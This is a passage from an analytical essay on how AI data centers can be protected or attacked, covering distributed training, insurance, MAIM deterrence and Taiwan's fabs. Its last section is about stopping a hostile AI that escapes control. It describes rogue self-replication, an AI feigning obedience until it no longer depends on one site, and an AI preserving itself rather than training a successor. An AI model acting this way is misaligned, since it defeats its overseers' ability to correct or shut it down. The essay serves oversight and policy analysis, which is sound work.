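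Fabs gain less from being small, because a fab with half the output still needs nearly every kind of tool.

### Training one model at several sites

Companies prefer to train a model on many chips close together because the chips constantly exchange results. Spreading the chips across distant sites protects training only if those sites can work on the same model without losing much time.

The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of training data, and calculates how the model should change to do better on that share. The sites exchange and combine these results, then update every copy in the same way before the next batch. Training slows down if the computers have to wait for the exchange.

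Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, and the exchange takes at most a quarter of a second:

slowdown = exchange time / processing time = 0.25 / 5 = 5 percent

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Most of the delay comes from the amount of data, so the links would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

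That design exists only on paper, but the available measurement is similar. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept more than 96 percent of the usual training speed, according to Aigazine. NVIDIA sells equipment for this kind of training, so it has an interest in good results. Two sites are also easier to coordinate than 23.

Some leading models have already been trained across several sites. *Multicluster training* cites Google's statement that it trained Gemini this way, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another example. xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says it is hard to know how much efficiency companies lose, but takes their push for giant campuses as a sign that the loss is substantial. Epoch AI gives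 other reasons for that push, such as simpler engineering and fewer permits. A company might also prefer one campus in case a future training method needs more communication than distant sites can handle.

Splitting a training run across several sites can make it easier to interrupt. If a run needs all 23 sites and each is available 99.9 percent of the time, the run can proceed only 97.7 percent of the time. Using several sites protects a run only if it can continue after losing one.

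Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested a method at Google that allows this. It divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model. The groups train independently and send parts of their updated models to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for missing groups. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could drop failed machines. The resulting models were about equally good.

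The method also needs much less communication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. If one data center fails, the run loses only that center's latest contribution.

This is good evidence that training can survive the loss of a site, but not yet for the largest models. Douillard and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and the chips that failed in their simulations later came back, as a destroyed site would not. If a company lost one of eight equal sites, the rest of the run would take about 14 percent longer. That is far better than stopping, but the company would still have lost an eighth of its accelerators.

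### Walls between the halls

Fire barriers are one of the few measures that protect the accelerators themselves. If walls divide a 100-megawatt building into ten equal compartments, a fire that stays in one can destroy at most $260 million of the building's $2.6 billion of servers and network equipment. The compartments also need separate air systems to keep smoke out, and batteries should have their own rooms, which they did not have in Daejeon.

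If all this added 2 percent to the cost of the buildings (an assumption), the campus would cost $240 million more. Containing one fire that would otherwise destroy a whole building would save about $3.4 billion, so the barriers would pay for themselves if the chance of such a fire over the life of the campus was more than about 7 percent. Ordinary fire walls could also limit the fire after a missile strike, though they would not stop the missile.

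### Putting a data center underground

Building underground protects hardware from blast and debris. Meduza reports that several European data centers occupy former Cold War shelters. But these centers are far smaller than an AI campus, and a small site can store enough fuel to run without outside power for some time.

A 1,000-megawatt campus could not do this for long. Generators use roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so the computers alone would need about 6 million liters a day, or 200 tanker trucks. The heat is just as hard to deal with. Storing a single day's heat underground, in water that warms by 20 degrees, would take:

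water needed = 86.4 million megajoules / (4.2 × 20 megajoules per cubic meter) ≈ 1 million cubic meters

A buried campus still needs power from outside and equipment on the surface to release its heat. An underground power plant would not solve the problem, because it would produce even more heat.

Burial mainly protects the accelerators, which may survive an attack but cannot work until the owner restores power and cooling. For comparison, Iran's Fordow enrichment plant was deep under a mountain and needed far less power than an AI campus, yet Iran stopped enriching uranium after the strikes of June 2025.

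### Air defense and the role of governments

Air defense could protect data, service and hardware at once, but only if it stops nearly everything. If defenders shoot down 90 percent of incoming weapons, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is:

1 − 0.90^10 = 65 percent

At 99 percent it falls to 10 percent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2022 that a new Patriot battery cost about $1.1 billion with its missiles. That is 3 percent of the price of the campus, not counting the crew or replacement missiles. Stein says drones often cost less than $50,000, so an attacker may be able to afford more weapons than the defender can stop. The successful strikes of 2026 show that air defenses can fail, but not how often, because attacks they stop attract less attention.

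Companies generally can't run their own air defenses, so they depend on governments to decide what to protect. The Atlantic Council points out that if Ukraine designated cloud systems as critical infrastructure, they would get priority for air defense, energy and reconstruction money. The same air defense batteries could also protect power stations or homes, so giving a data center priority would leave something else less protected.

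Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), argues that data centers are hard to defend because they are large, immobile and tightly integrated. He says cloud companies in the Gulf cannot reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't happen again, but that governments and companies can reduce the risk. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends that Congress update security rules for data centers, including protection against physical attack.

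Governments can also influence where companies build. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks whether states should physically separate civilian data centers from military ones. Separation would give an enemy less reason to attack the civilian sites, but governments would lose the convenience and low prices of shared clouds.

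### Spare parts and secret locations

Stocks of spare parts shorten repairs, and make most sense for equipment that costs little compared with the losses from waiting for a replacement. Six spare transformers at, say, $10 million each would cost $60 million and might save the owner a wait of more than two years, during which $26 billion of computers could sit idle. American utilities have shared spare transformers since 2006 under an agreement that covers terrorist attacks.

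Spare accelerators are a much worse investment. A 10 percent reserve would cost about $2.6 billion and lose value quickly as better chips came out. It would be better to install the chips at another site and use them.

Secrecy, which Yandex is trying with its new availability zones, costs little but works only for small sites. The Lowy Institute argues that even undisclosed data centers are easy to find, because they need good supplies of power and water and satellites can see their outdoor equipment. This is certainly true of a campus that draws as much electricity as a large city. A few racks in an ordinary office building are easier to hide, but the other tenants may not know they share the building with a target.

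### War insurance in the Gulf

Insurance pays for some damage but doesn't prevent it, and its price is a rough guide to the danger. Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so war cover is bought separately. Hoffman (2026) reports in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* that $100 million of this cover cost $250,000 a year before the Gulf war and $5 million by April. The most that a developer could buy for one data center had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million.

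Insuring the whole hypothetical campus at the wartime rate would cost $1.9 billion a year, but insurers would cover less than 0.3 percent of its value. The campus would have been too large to insure fully even before the war.

The customers of a damaged site may also lose money. *A New Risk Landscape for AI Infrastructure* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, advises companies to check that their insurance covers interruptions at their suppliers and to look for gaps in war exclusions. An insurance payment doesn't put the owner ahead of other buyers waiting for transformers or chips.

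### The bill for a 1,000-megawatt campus

Slower computing and more expensive buildings could each add more to the cost of dividing the campus than the network would. Epoch AI's prices come to about $59,700 per kilometer for fiber and $4.8 million per site for switches. Linking five sites with 1,500 kilometers of fiber would cost about $114 million. Making up for a 5 percent slowdown would take 5 percent more capacity, which would cost $1.9 billion. If separate sites also made the buildings 10 percent more expensive, that would add $1.2 billion.

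| Measure | What it mainly protects | Extra cost | Share of $38 billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of 100,000 terabytes | Data | $24 million a year | Under 0.1% a year | Typical cloud price |
| Six spare transformers | Service, by shortening repairs | $60 million | 0.2% | Assumed price |
| Fire barriers | Hardware | $240 million | 0.6% | Assumed 2% of buildings |
| One air-defense battery | All three, if it works | $1.1 billion, plus crew | 3% | 2022 estimate |
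| Five sites instead of one | Service | $3.2 billion | 8% | Epoch AI prices, plus assumed building costs |
| Spare 200-megawatt site | Service | $7.6 billion | 20% | Epoch AI prices |
| Burial | Hardware | $12 billion | 32% | Assumes building costs double |
| Duplicate campus | Service | $38 billion | 100% | Epoch AI prices |

Backup copies, spare transformers and fire barriers together cost less than 1 percent as much as the campus. They are worth buying almost anywhere because they also help after accidents.

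Burial is harder to justify. If war insurance prices reflected the true risk, attacks would cause an average annual loss of 0.25 percent of the campus's value at the prewar Gulf rate, or $95 million. Even if burial prevented all of it, the owner would need 126 years to recover the $12 billion cost. At the wartime rate, it would take just over six years. Both periods would be longer in practice, because premiums include the insurer's profit and burial would not prevent every loss. An American company far from any war would have little commercial reason to build underground, though a government that considered the campus vital might pay for it.

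## The threat to strike a rival's data centers as a deterrent

A government might also want a rival's data centers to stay vulnerable to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain lasting dominance through AI, and that a rival who expected this would hold back. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

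They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. They think the most likely way to reach it quickly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and might fit ten years of progress into one. Other countries would have a reason to stop a country that tried this, because it could overpower them if it controlled the result and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

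"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, moves to overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and ends with threats against assets unrelated to AI. The paper says physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the argument as three claims that lead to two conclusions. Dividing it into five premises makes it easier to see what the critics dispute:

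- Rivals can see a dangerous project in time.
- They can disable it.
- The damage lasts long enough to matter.
- The project's owner believes the threat.
- Retaliation stays limited.

### Seeing a project in time

A giant data center is hard to hide, but a satellite image doesn't show what its computers are calculating. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a recursion could move too fast for outsiders to notice it and respond. It could also happen gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the researchers' work, so there may never be one step that clearly justifies an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, adds that sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard.

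Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that, in most projections, a recursion of AI systems improving AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But a power grid failure would be obvious, while a lab that had just automated its research might look from outside like any lab making good progress.

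Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Espionage could provide that information instead, since security at most labs is lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. But a spy's report might not be strong enough evidence to justify starting a war.

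Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that in arms control, the access that reassures an inspector can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. This is a particular problem for MAIM because the inspecting country is also the one threatening to attack. Daley adds that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rivals any warning.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute, which are easier to monitor. This resembles the 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for an international moratorium that its members would enforce by airstrike if necessary. Countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which MAIM is meant to preserve.

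### Disabling it for long enough

In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued, in one of the first critiques of MAIM, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, propose disabling only one dangerous project. They say data centers above ground cannot be defended against the fastest missiles, and that burying them would make construction take three to five times as long.

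How much an attacker would have to destroy depends on how far ahead the rival is. Suppose both countries' computing power doubles every nine months, and one is ahead by L months. To cancel the lead on the day of the attack, the other must destroy:

share of the rival's compute = 1 − 2^(−L/9)

| Lead in compute | Share to destroy | Lead nine months later, if new chips keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
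| 3 months | 21% | 1.6 months |
| 6 months | 37% | 3.3 months |
| 12 months | 60% | 7.3 months |

If the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, it has about 27 million H100-equivalents. To cancel a six-month lead, an attacker would have to destroy 10 million of them, more than twice the combined total at the world's five largest sites. Even then, more than half of the lead would return within nine months.

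Hitting a single company is easier. Destroying a campus with a quarter of a company's compute would set the company back 9 × log2(1 / 0.75), or about 3.7, months of growth. But a government that considered the project vital could order other companies to lend it accelerators, and the setback might then last only as long as the move.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model if somebody tampers with the training. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese teams regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but neither side ever halted the other. This is weak evidence because an exercise partly reflects its designers' assumptions, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

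Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because sabotage would slow a bid for dominance, force the rival to spend money on protection and show that worse could follow. They also say powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. The lead would then not grow back as it does in the table, so chip supply may matter more to their argument than the data centers do. Still, a threat to delay a project falls well short of the original claim that competitors would disable it before it neared completion.

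The deterrent may also weaken over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better chips and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for progress beyond today's frontier. Companies are still building giant campuses, so this has not happened yet.

### Whether the rival would believe the threat

Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens harm that outweighs the gain. Sabotaging only a rival's AI project is denial. Rehman and his RAND colleagues object that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

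A little algebra shows when they are right. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain if the project survives, and C the extra cost of trying and failing. The rival holds back only if:

q × C > (1 − q) × G, or equivalently q > G / (G + C)

If a state would gain nine times as much from succeeding as it would lose from being sabotaged, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter it. If the gain is 99 times the loss, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the gain as something close to control of the world, which implies that sabotage must be almost certain to succeed. MIRI concludes that states would also have to threaten broader punishment, which is more dangerous.

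By the same formula, MAIM should work somewhat better against a leader who thinks superintelligence might escape control, or who is simply cautious, because that leader will put a lower value on G. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as recursion, where fear of losing control should be greatest, but the leaders who most need deterring don't share that fear.

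A country that threatens a strike must also be willing to carry it out. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, and he notes that a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to block the attack. He wrote early in 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get decisively ahead, since they are probably only months apart.

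Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage in response as self-defense. They expect others to agree eventually, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may change, but the threat has to be believable before the crisis, and the change might come only afterward.

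### Keeping retaliation limited

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to stop sabotage from turning into a general war. Rivals would explain in advance how their responses would escalate, so that neither mistook a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They would build data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses in 1972.

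*Against racing to AGI* explains why the argument for deterrence includes advice against fortification. If AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power risks nuclear war.

Mazarr thinks MAIM misreads the Cold War, in which peace held because each side could survive a first strike and hit back. MAIM instead depends on each side being ready to strike first. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, then disperse, hide and defend their sites in case the promise failed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack.

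Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, since a government that feared for its survival might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a government could act on a false alarm more easily if it had already prepared its attack and an agreement had left the target sites exposed.

Commercial decisions may undermine such an agreement anyway. Companies have good reasons to spread their computers over several sites and keep copies of their models elsewhere, and both practices make an attack less useful.

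### Do the strikes of 2026 support the argument?

Kutuzov, writing for an investment news site, compared the Gulf strikes with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected physical attacks to be unnecessary, and Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers almost exactly a year later. But Iran wasn't trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, and neither were Russia and Ukraine.

Parts of the argument for dismissing the strikes as evidence are less accurate than they sound. The argument is that the strikes hit thinly defended sites, during wars, and never touched a nuclear power's leading AI project at home in peacetime.

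Some of the sites were in well-defended places. Marks writes in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the UAE's sophisticated air defenses intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles. He asks whether the UAE arranged those defenses to cover the data centers or treated the centers as ordinary commercial property. In June, PBS's *Ukraine's latest long-range strikes on Russia hit a major natural gas plant* (2026) reported that Moscow had ordered some air defenses moved from Russia's regions to the capital and a bridge to Crimea. Yandex's three damaged sites are in the regions, so they may have had little protection by October, though this is a guess.

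All the strikes took place during wars, when the attackers had already accepted the consequences of fighting. A country that carried out a MAIM threat in peacetime would be starting the conflict.

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has struck a leading AI developer inside nuclear-armed Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The target was Yandex, one of Russia's two main developers of language models, whose Sasovo site reportedly housed two of its three AI supercomputers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*. This is only mild evidence that retaliation can stay limited, because the two countries had been bombing each other for years and Russia had less at stake than a leader in AI would. Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia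 is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. No one has attacked a frontier AI project in its home country in peacetime.

Amazon's Gulf sites show that equipment can stay out of use for months, and RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business* says the Yandex repairs will reportedly take months too. The effect on AI work is much less clear. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) appeared on October 23, a week after Martin said he expected a further setback because Russia could not easily replace the chips in Yandex's supercomputers. Both came before Yandex announced that the supercomputers had survived and been moved. If that is true, the attacks closed the buildings for months but delayed the AI work by weeks.

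Russia and Ukraine both had exposed data centers, but this deterred neither country from striking the other. Ukraine retaliated for Russia's strikes, and Russia then struck again.

Iran's threats had more effect. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the attacks as part of an attempt to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, and a researcher at Georgia Tech thinks Iran may have been punishing the UAE for its American ties. In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that the attempt to discourage AI construction in the Gulf had failed. But by September the UAE was reportedly revising its plans, and in October Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets again if fighting resumed. Threats like these may change where companies build, but there is little sign that they have made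 anyone less eager to build.

The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is a closer match, a comparison Hendrycks and Khoja also make. The strikes stopped known enrichment for months. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and a larger war began the following year.

### Threatening to destroy Taiwan's fabs

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris made a similar proposal in "Broken Nest", a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They doubted that the United States could still be sure of defeating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, so they wanted to make the island not worth taking. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, perhaps using an automatic mechanism, and the United States would plan to evacuate the engineers.

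Taiwan's threat to destroy its own fabs if invaded avoids several of MAIM's problems. An invasion is far easier to see than an AI recursively improving itself, Taiwan already controls the fabs, and replacing them would take years. But it is harder to believe that Taiwan would carry out the threat. Once an invasion was succeeding, destroying the fabs would ruin the livelihoods of the people the threat was meant to protect. An automatic mechanism would remove the need for Taiwan's leaders to make that decision, but it might go off by mistake, and it would be hard to program for a blockade or the seizure of a small island.

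Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that this was unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable. After an American congressman raised the idea in 2023 of blowing them up, Taiwan's defense minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. A threat to disable the machines would be more believable than a threat to demolish the fabs, because disabling them would do Taiwan less harm and might be reversible.

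It is also doubtful that China wants Taiwan for its chips. Beijing claimed the island decades before TSMC existed. Losing the fabs would badly hurt China's electronics industry, but American export controls already keep China from getting most advanced AI chips, while nearly three quarters of new AI compute goes to the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to lead to war. The loss of TSMC would hold back the United States more than China in AI, so if Beijing's greatest fear were an American lead, threatening to destroy the fabs could make an invasion more attractive.

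## Could people stop a hostile AI by destroying its computers?

Destroying a data center might stop a hostile AI, because an AI has to run on computers, most powerful computers sit in large buildings, and the wars of 2026 showed that drones and missiles can put such buildings out of use for months. Unlike a threat, which works only on a government or company that fears losing the data center, destruction might work even if nobody was afraid.

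A hostile AI here means an AI system that has escaped human control and works against people on a large scale. For people to stop one by destroying its computers, six things have to be true:

- The AI needs large data centers.
- People can find them.
- People can strike in time.
- Destruction outpaces rebuilding.
- Whatever survives is too little for the AI to win.
- People can bear the loss of their own services.

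The best-known proposal to bomb data centers is to do it before a dangerous AI exists. In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and the tracking of every GPU sale. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." With such an early strike, as with the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, the attacker would not have to worry about surviving copies of the AI. Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone if its makers get it wrong the first time, so he would not rely on bombing one that was already out of control.

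RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the most direct study of how to fight an AI that is already loose. Vermeer examined three measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the hostile one or take its computing resources. He found none of them reliable. He left out strikes on power stations and computers because a first look suggested that they would be hard to carry out worldwide. That is reasonable for an AI that has already spread around the globe, but it means the study doesn't assess what strikes could do against one that still depends on a few large sites.

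### How much hardware a hostile AI would need

Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than running millions of copies or training a successor. The companies with the strongest models don't publish how large those models are, but large open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The accelerators that run the model need enough combined memory to hold its 1.56 terabytes of weights. The official minimum is one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack, which also ran the model on 32 older H100s for $64 an hour. AMD split it across eight of its own accelerators. The model card recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Spheron, another cloud company,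 but that is for serving many users efficiently.

One loaded copy can also do many jobs at once. A user who described his setup on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* ran the model on 16 H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory. It handled 54 requests at the same time and produced about 147 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second between them. Each job therefore advanced at about the speed of slow speech. At that rate, a million simultaneous jobs would need:

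1,000,000 / 54 × 16 ≈ 296,000 accelerators

That is less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute and about a quarter of Colossus 2's. The true number is probably lower, because the user had not reached the limit of his machines and newer chips run this model faster.

Smaller models need even less hardware. Google's Gemma 4 26B fits on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*. A model of that size would be a weak enemy, but mid-sized models are improving fast. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Kimi K3. The model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and independent work. It beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one test of tool use, but is well behind the leading companies' models on expert-level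 science.

Training a model from scratch takes more hardware, though not always a giant campus. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, planned to train its 688-billion-parameter model for 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At about 2.3 H100s per B200, that is roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents, about as many as Yandex's three supercomputers have. But the plan covers only the main stage of training, and the model competes with other open-weight models rather than with the strongest ones. A hostile AI that wanted a successor better than any model the leading companies have would probably need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, unless it found much more efficient methods.

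| Task | Hardware | Approximate share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Run one small model | One consumer graphics card | Negligible |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 B300s, 16 H200s or 32 H100s | Less than a millionth |
| Run a million jobs on Kimi K3 | About 300,000 H200s, probably fewer | Under 1% |
| Train a model like A.X K2 | 512 B200s for 70 days | 0.003% |
| Train a new frontier model | Hundreds of thousands of accelerators | 1% or more |

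An AI might also decide not to train a successor. *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI*, a forum essay, describes an AI that considers training one too risky because the successor might not share its goals, a problem AI companies also have with their own models. Such an AI would try to preserve itself instead, and destroying every training campus would hardly affect it.

A hostile AI needs large data centers to train a frontier model, but not to survive. Running millions of jobs takes a lot of accelerators, but they can be spread across thousands of places because each copy of the AI works on its own.

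### Finding the machines

Satellites can easily spot a 1,000-megawatt campus, but the 16 H200 GPUs that ran Kimi K3 draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, about as much as two ordinary racks. A room holding them would look like any other office server room.

Not even all the larger sites are known. If an attacker destroyed all 86 sites that Epoch AI was tracking in September, about 21 million H100-equivalents would remain elsewhere. Governments could find many more sites from sales records and electricity data, but chip smuggling into China shows how incomplete sales records can be.

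It is also easier to find a data center than to know what runs inside it. An operator who rents out thousands of servers may not know that one customer is an AI, or a person working for one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) argues that a strong AI runs on many computers and systems, so unplugging one would not stop it. Vox argued in January 2026 that shutting down an AI that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

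*You Can't Just Unplug Superintelligence*, another forum essay, compares AI models to computer viruses such as the Morris worm of 1988, which kept spreading no matter how many machines people unplugged. AI models can be copied too, but the comparison exaggerates how easily a strong AI could spread. A virus is tiny and runs on almost any computer, whereas each copy of Kimi K3 needs more than a terabyte of fast memory to run. Millions of suitable accelerators exist, but nearly all of them have owners who pay for the electricity and want to use them for something else.

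In "The Rogue Replication Threat Model" (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, examined how AI agents might spread without permission, fund themselves and become too scattered for the authorities to shut down. No model could do this at the time. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models still posed no credible threat of copying themselves out of control, but could do many of the necessary tasks and were improving rapidly. That finding is now too old to be reassuring. The hardware limits have changed less, so the number of suitable machines a hostile AI could get and keep may matter more than its ability to copy itself.

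### Striking in time

A strike is most likely to work while the AI is still in one or two places, but at that point it may have done nothing visibly wrong. An AI that understood its position would have strong reason to be useful and obedient until it no longer depended on its original site, and by then its owners would be making money from it.

Suppose a government has three opportunities to destroy an AI's computers. Over time, the evidence that the AI is hostile gets stronger, but the AI also spreads.

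| Moment | Chance that the AI is hostile | Chance that a strike would stop it | Chance that a strike prevents a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Middle | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Late | 95% | 2% | 2% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. If a strike did a tenth as much harm as losing to the AI, it would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 10 percent chance of preventing the disaster. Only the middle moment meets that threshold, and even then the government would probably be bombing a harmless system. In reality, nobody would know these numbers, and the middle moment might last only a few days.

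Switching the computers off does much less harm than bombing them, because the owner can switch them back on after a false alarm. If a shutdown did only a hundredth as much harm as losing to the AI, and worked as well as a strike, it would be worth trying at all three moments. Vermeer also thinks that cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would often be better than more drastic measures when people know where the AI is. Most new AI compute is installed in the United States, whose government could try to order a shutdown without using military force. Strikes would matter mainly where an owner or a foreign government refused to shut down the computers, or where the AI had gained control of the site.

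Owners might well refuse to shut down an AI. A company told to shut down its most profitable system would ask for proof, and the proof might consist of a disputed technical analysis. A competitor could also have raised the alarm for its own benefit. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the legal and technical means for an international "off switch" in advance. This would save time in a crisis, but governments would still need to agree that the crisis was real.

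Finding out that an AI is behind an attack could take a while. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second round, about a week later in the game, when the agents were already spreading through computers around the world. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack. The exercise's designers chose the delay, so it doesn't predict how long a real investigation would take. But a week is not unusually long for tracing a cyberattack, and an AI could copy itself in far less time.

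Foreign sites are the hardest case because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and both have nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should be willing to accept some risk of one. He later explained that he did not mean using nuclear weapons first.

Readers of his article disagreed about whether such strikes would lead to war. One pointed out that Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and neither attack started a war. Another replied that both targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. A third said that accepting a much higher risk of nuclear war made sense for someone 99 percent sure of doom, as he took Yudkowsky to be, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put the risk of doom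 below 20 percent.

Ukraine's wartime attacks on Yandex are little help in predicting how the US or Chinese government would respond to losing its most valuable AI project, especially if it believed the AI was safe.

### Keeping the computers from coming back

People have a big advantage over a hostile AI in rebuilding. A rival state can repair its data centers and buy new chips, but an AI can get new chips only from factories that people run, and people can stop supplying it without destroying anything.

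Chipmaking is so concentrated that a few governments could stop most of the supply within weeks. They would not have to give up phones and laptops, because AI chips use only a small share of the most advanced processor wafers. Stopping only the advanced packaging of AI chips might be enough.

If production continued, strikes alone would be close to hopeless. At the current pace of growth, attackers would have to destroy half of the world's AI compute every nine months just to keep the total from rising. Half of today's total is 19 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the combined capacity of the five largest sites.

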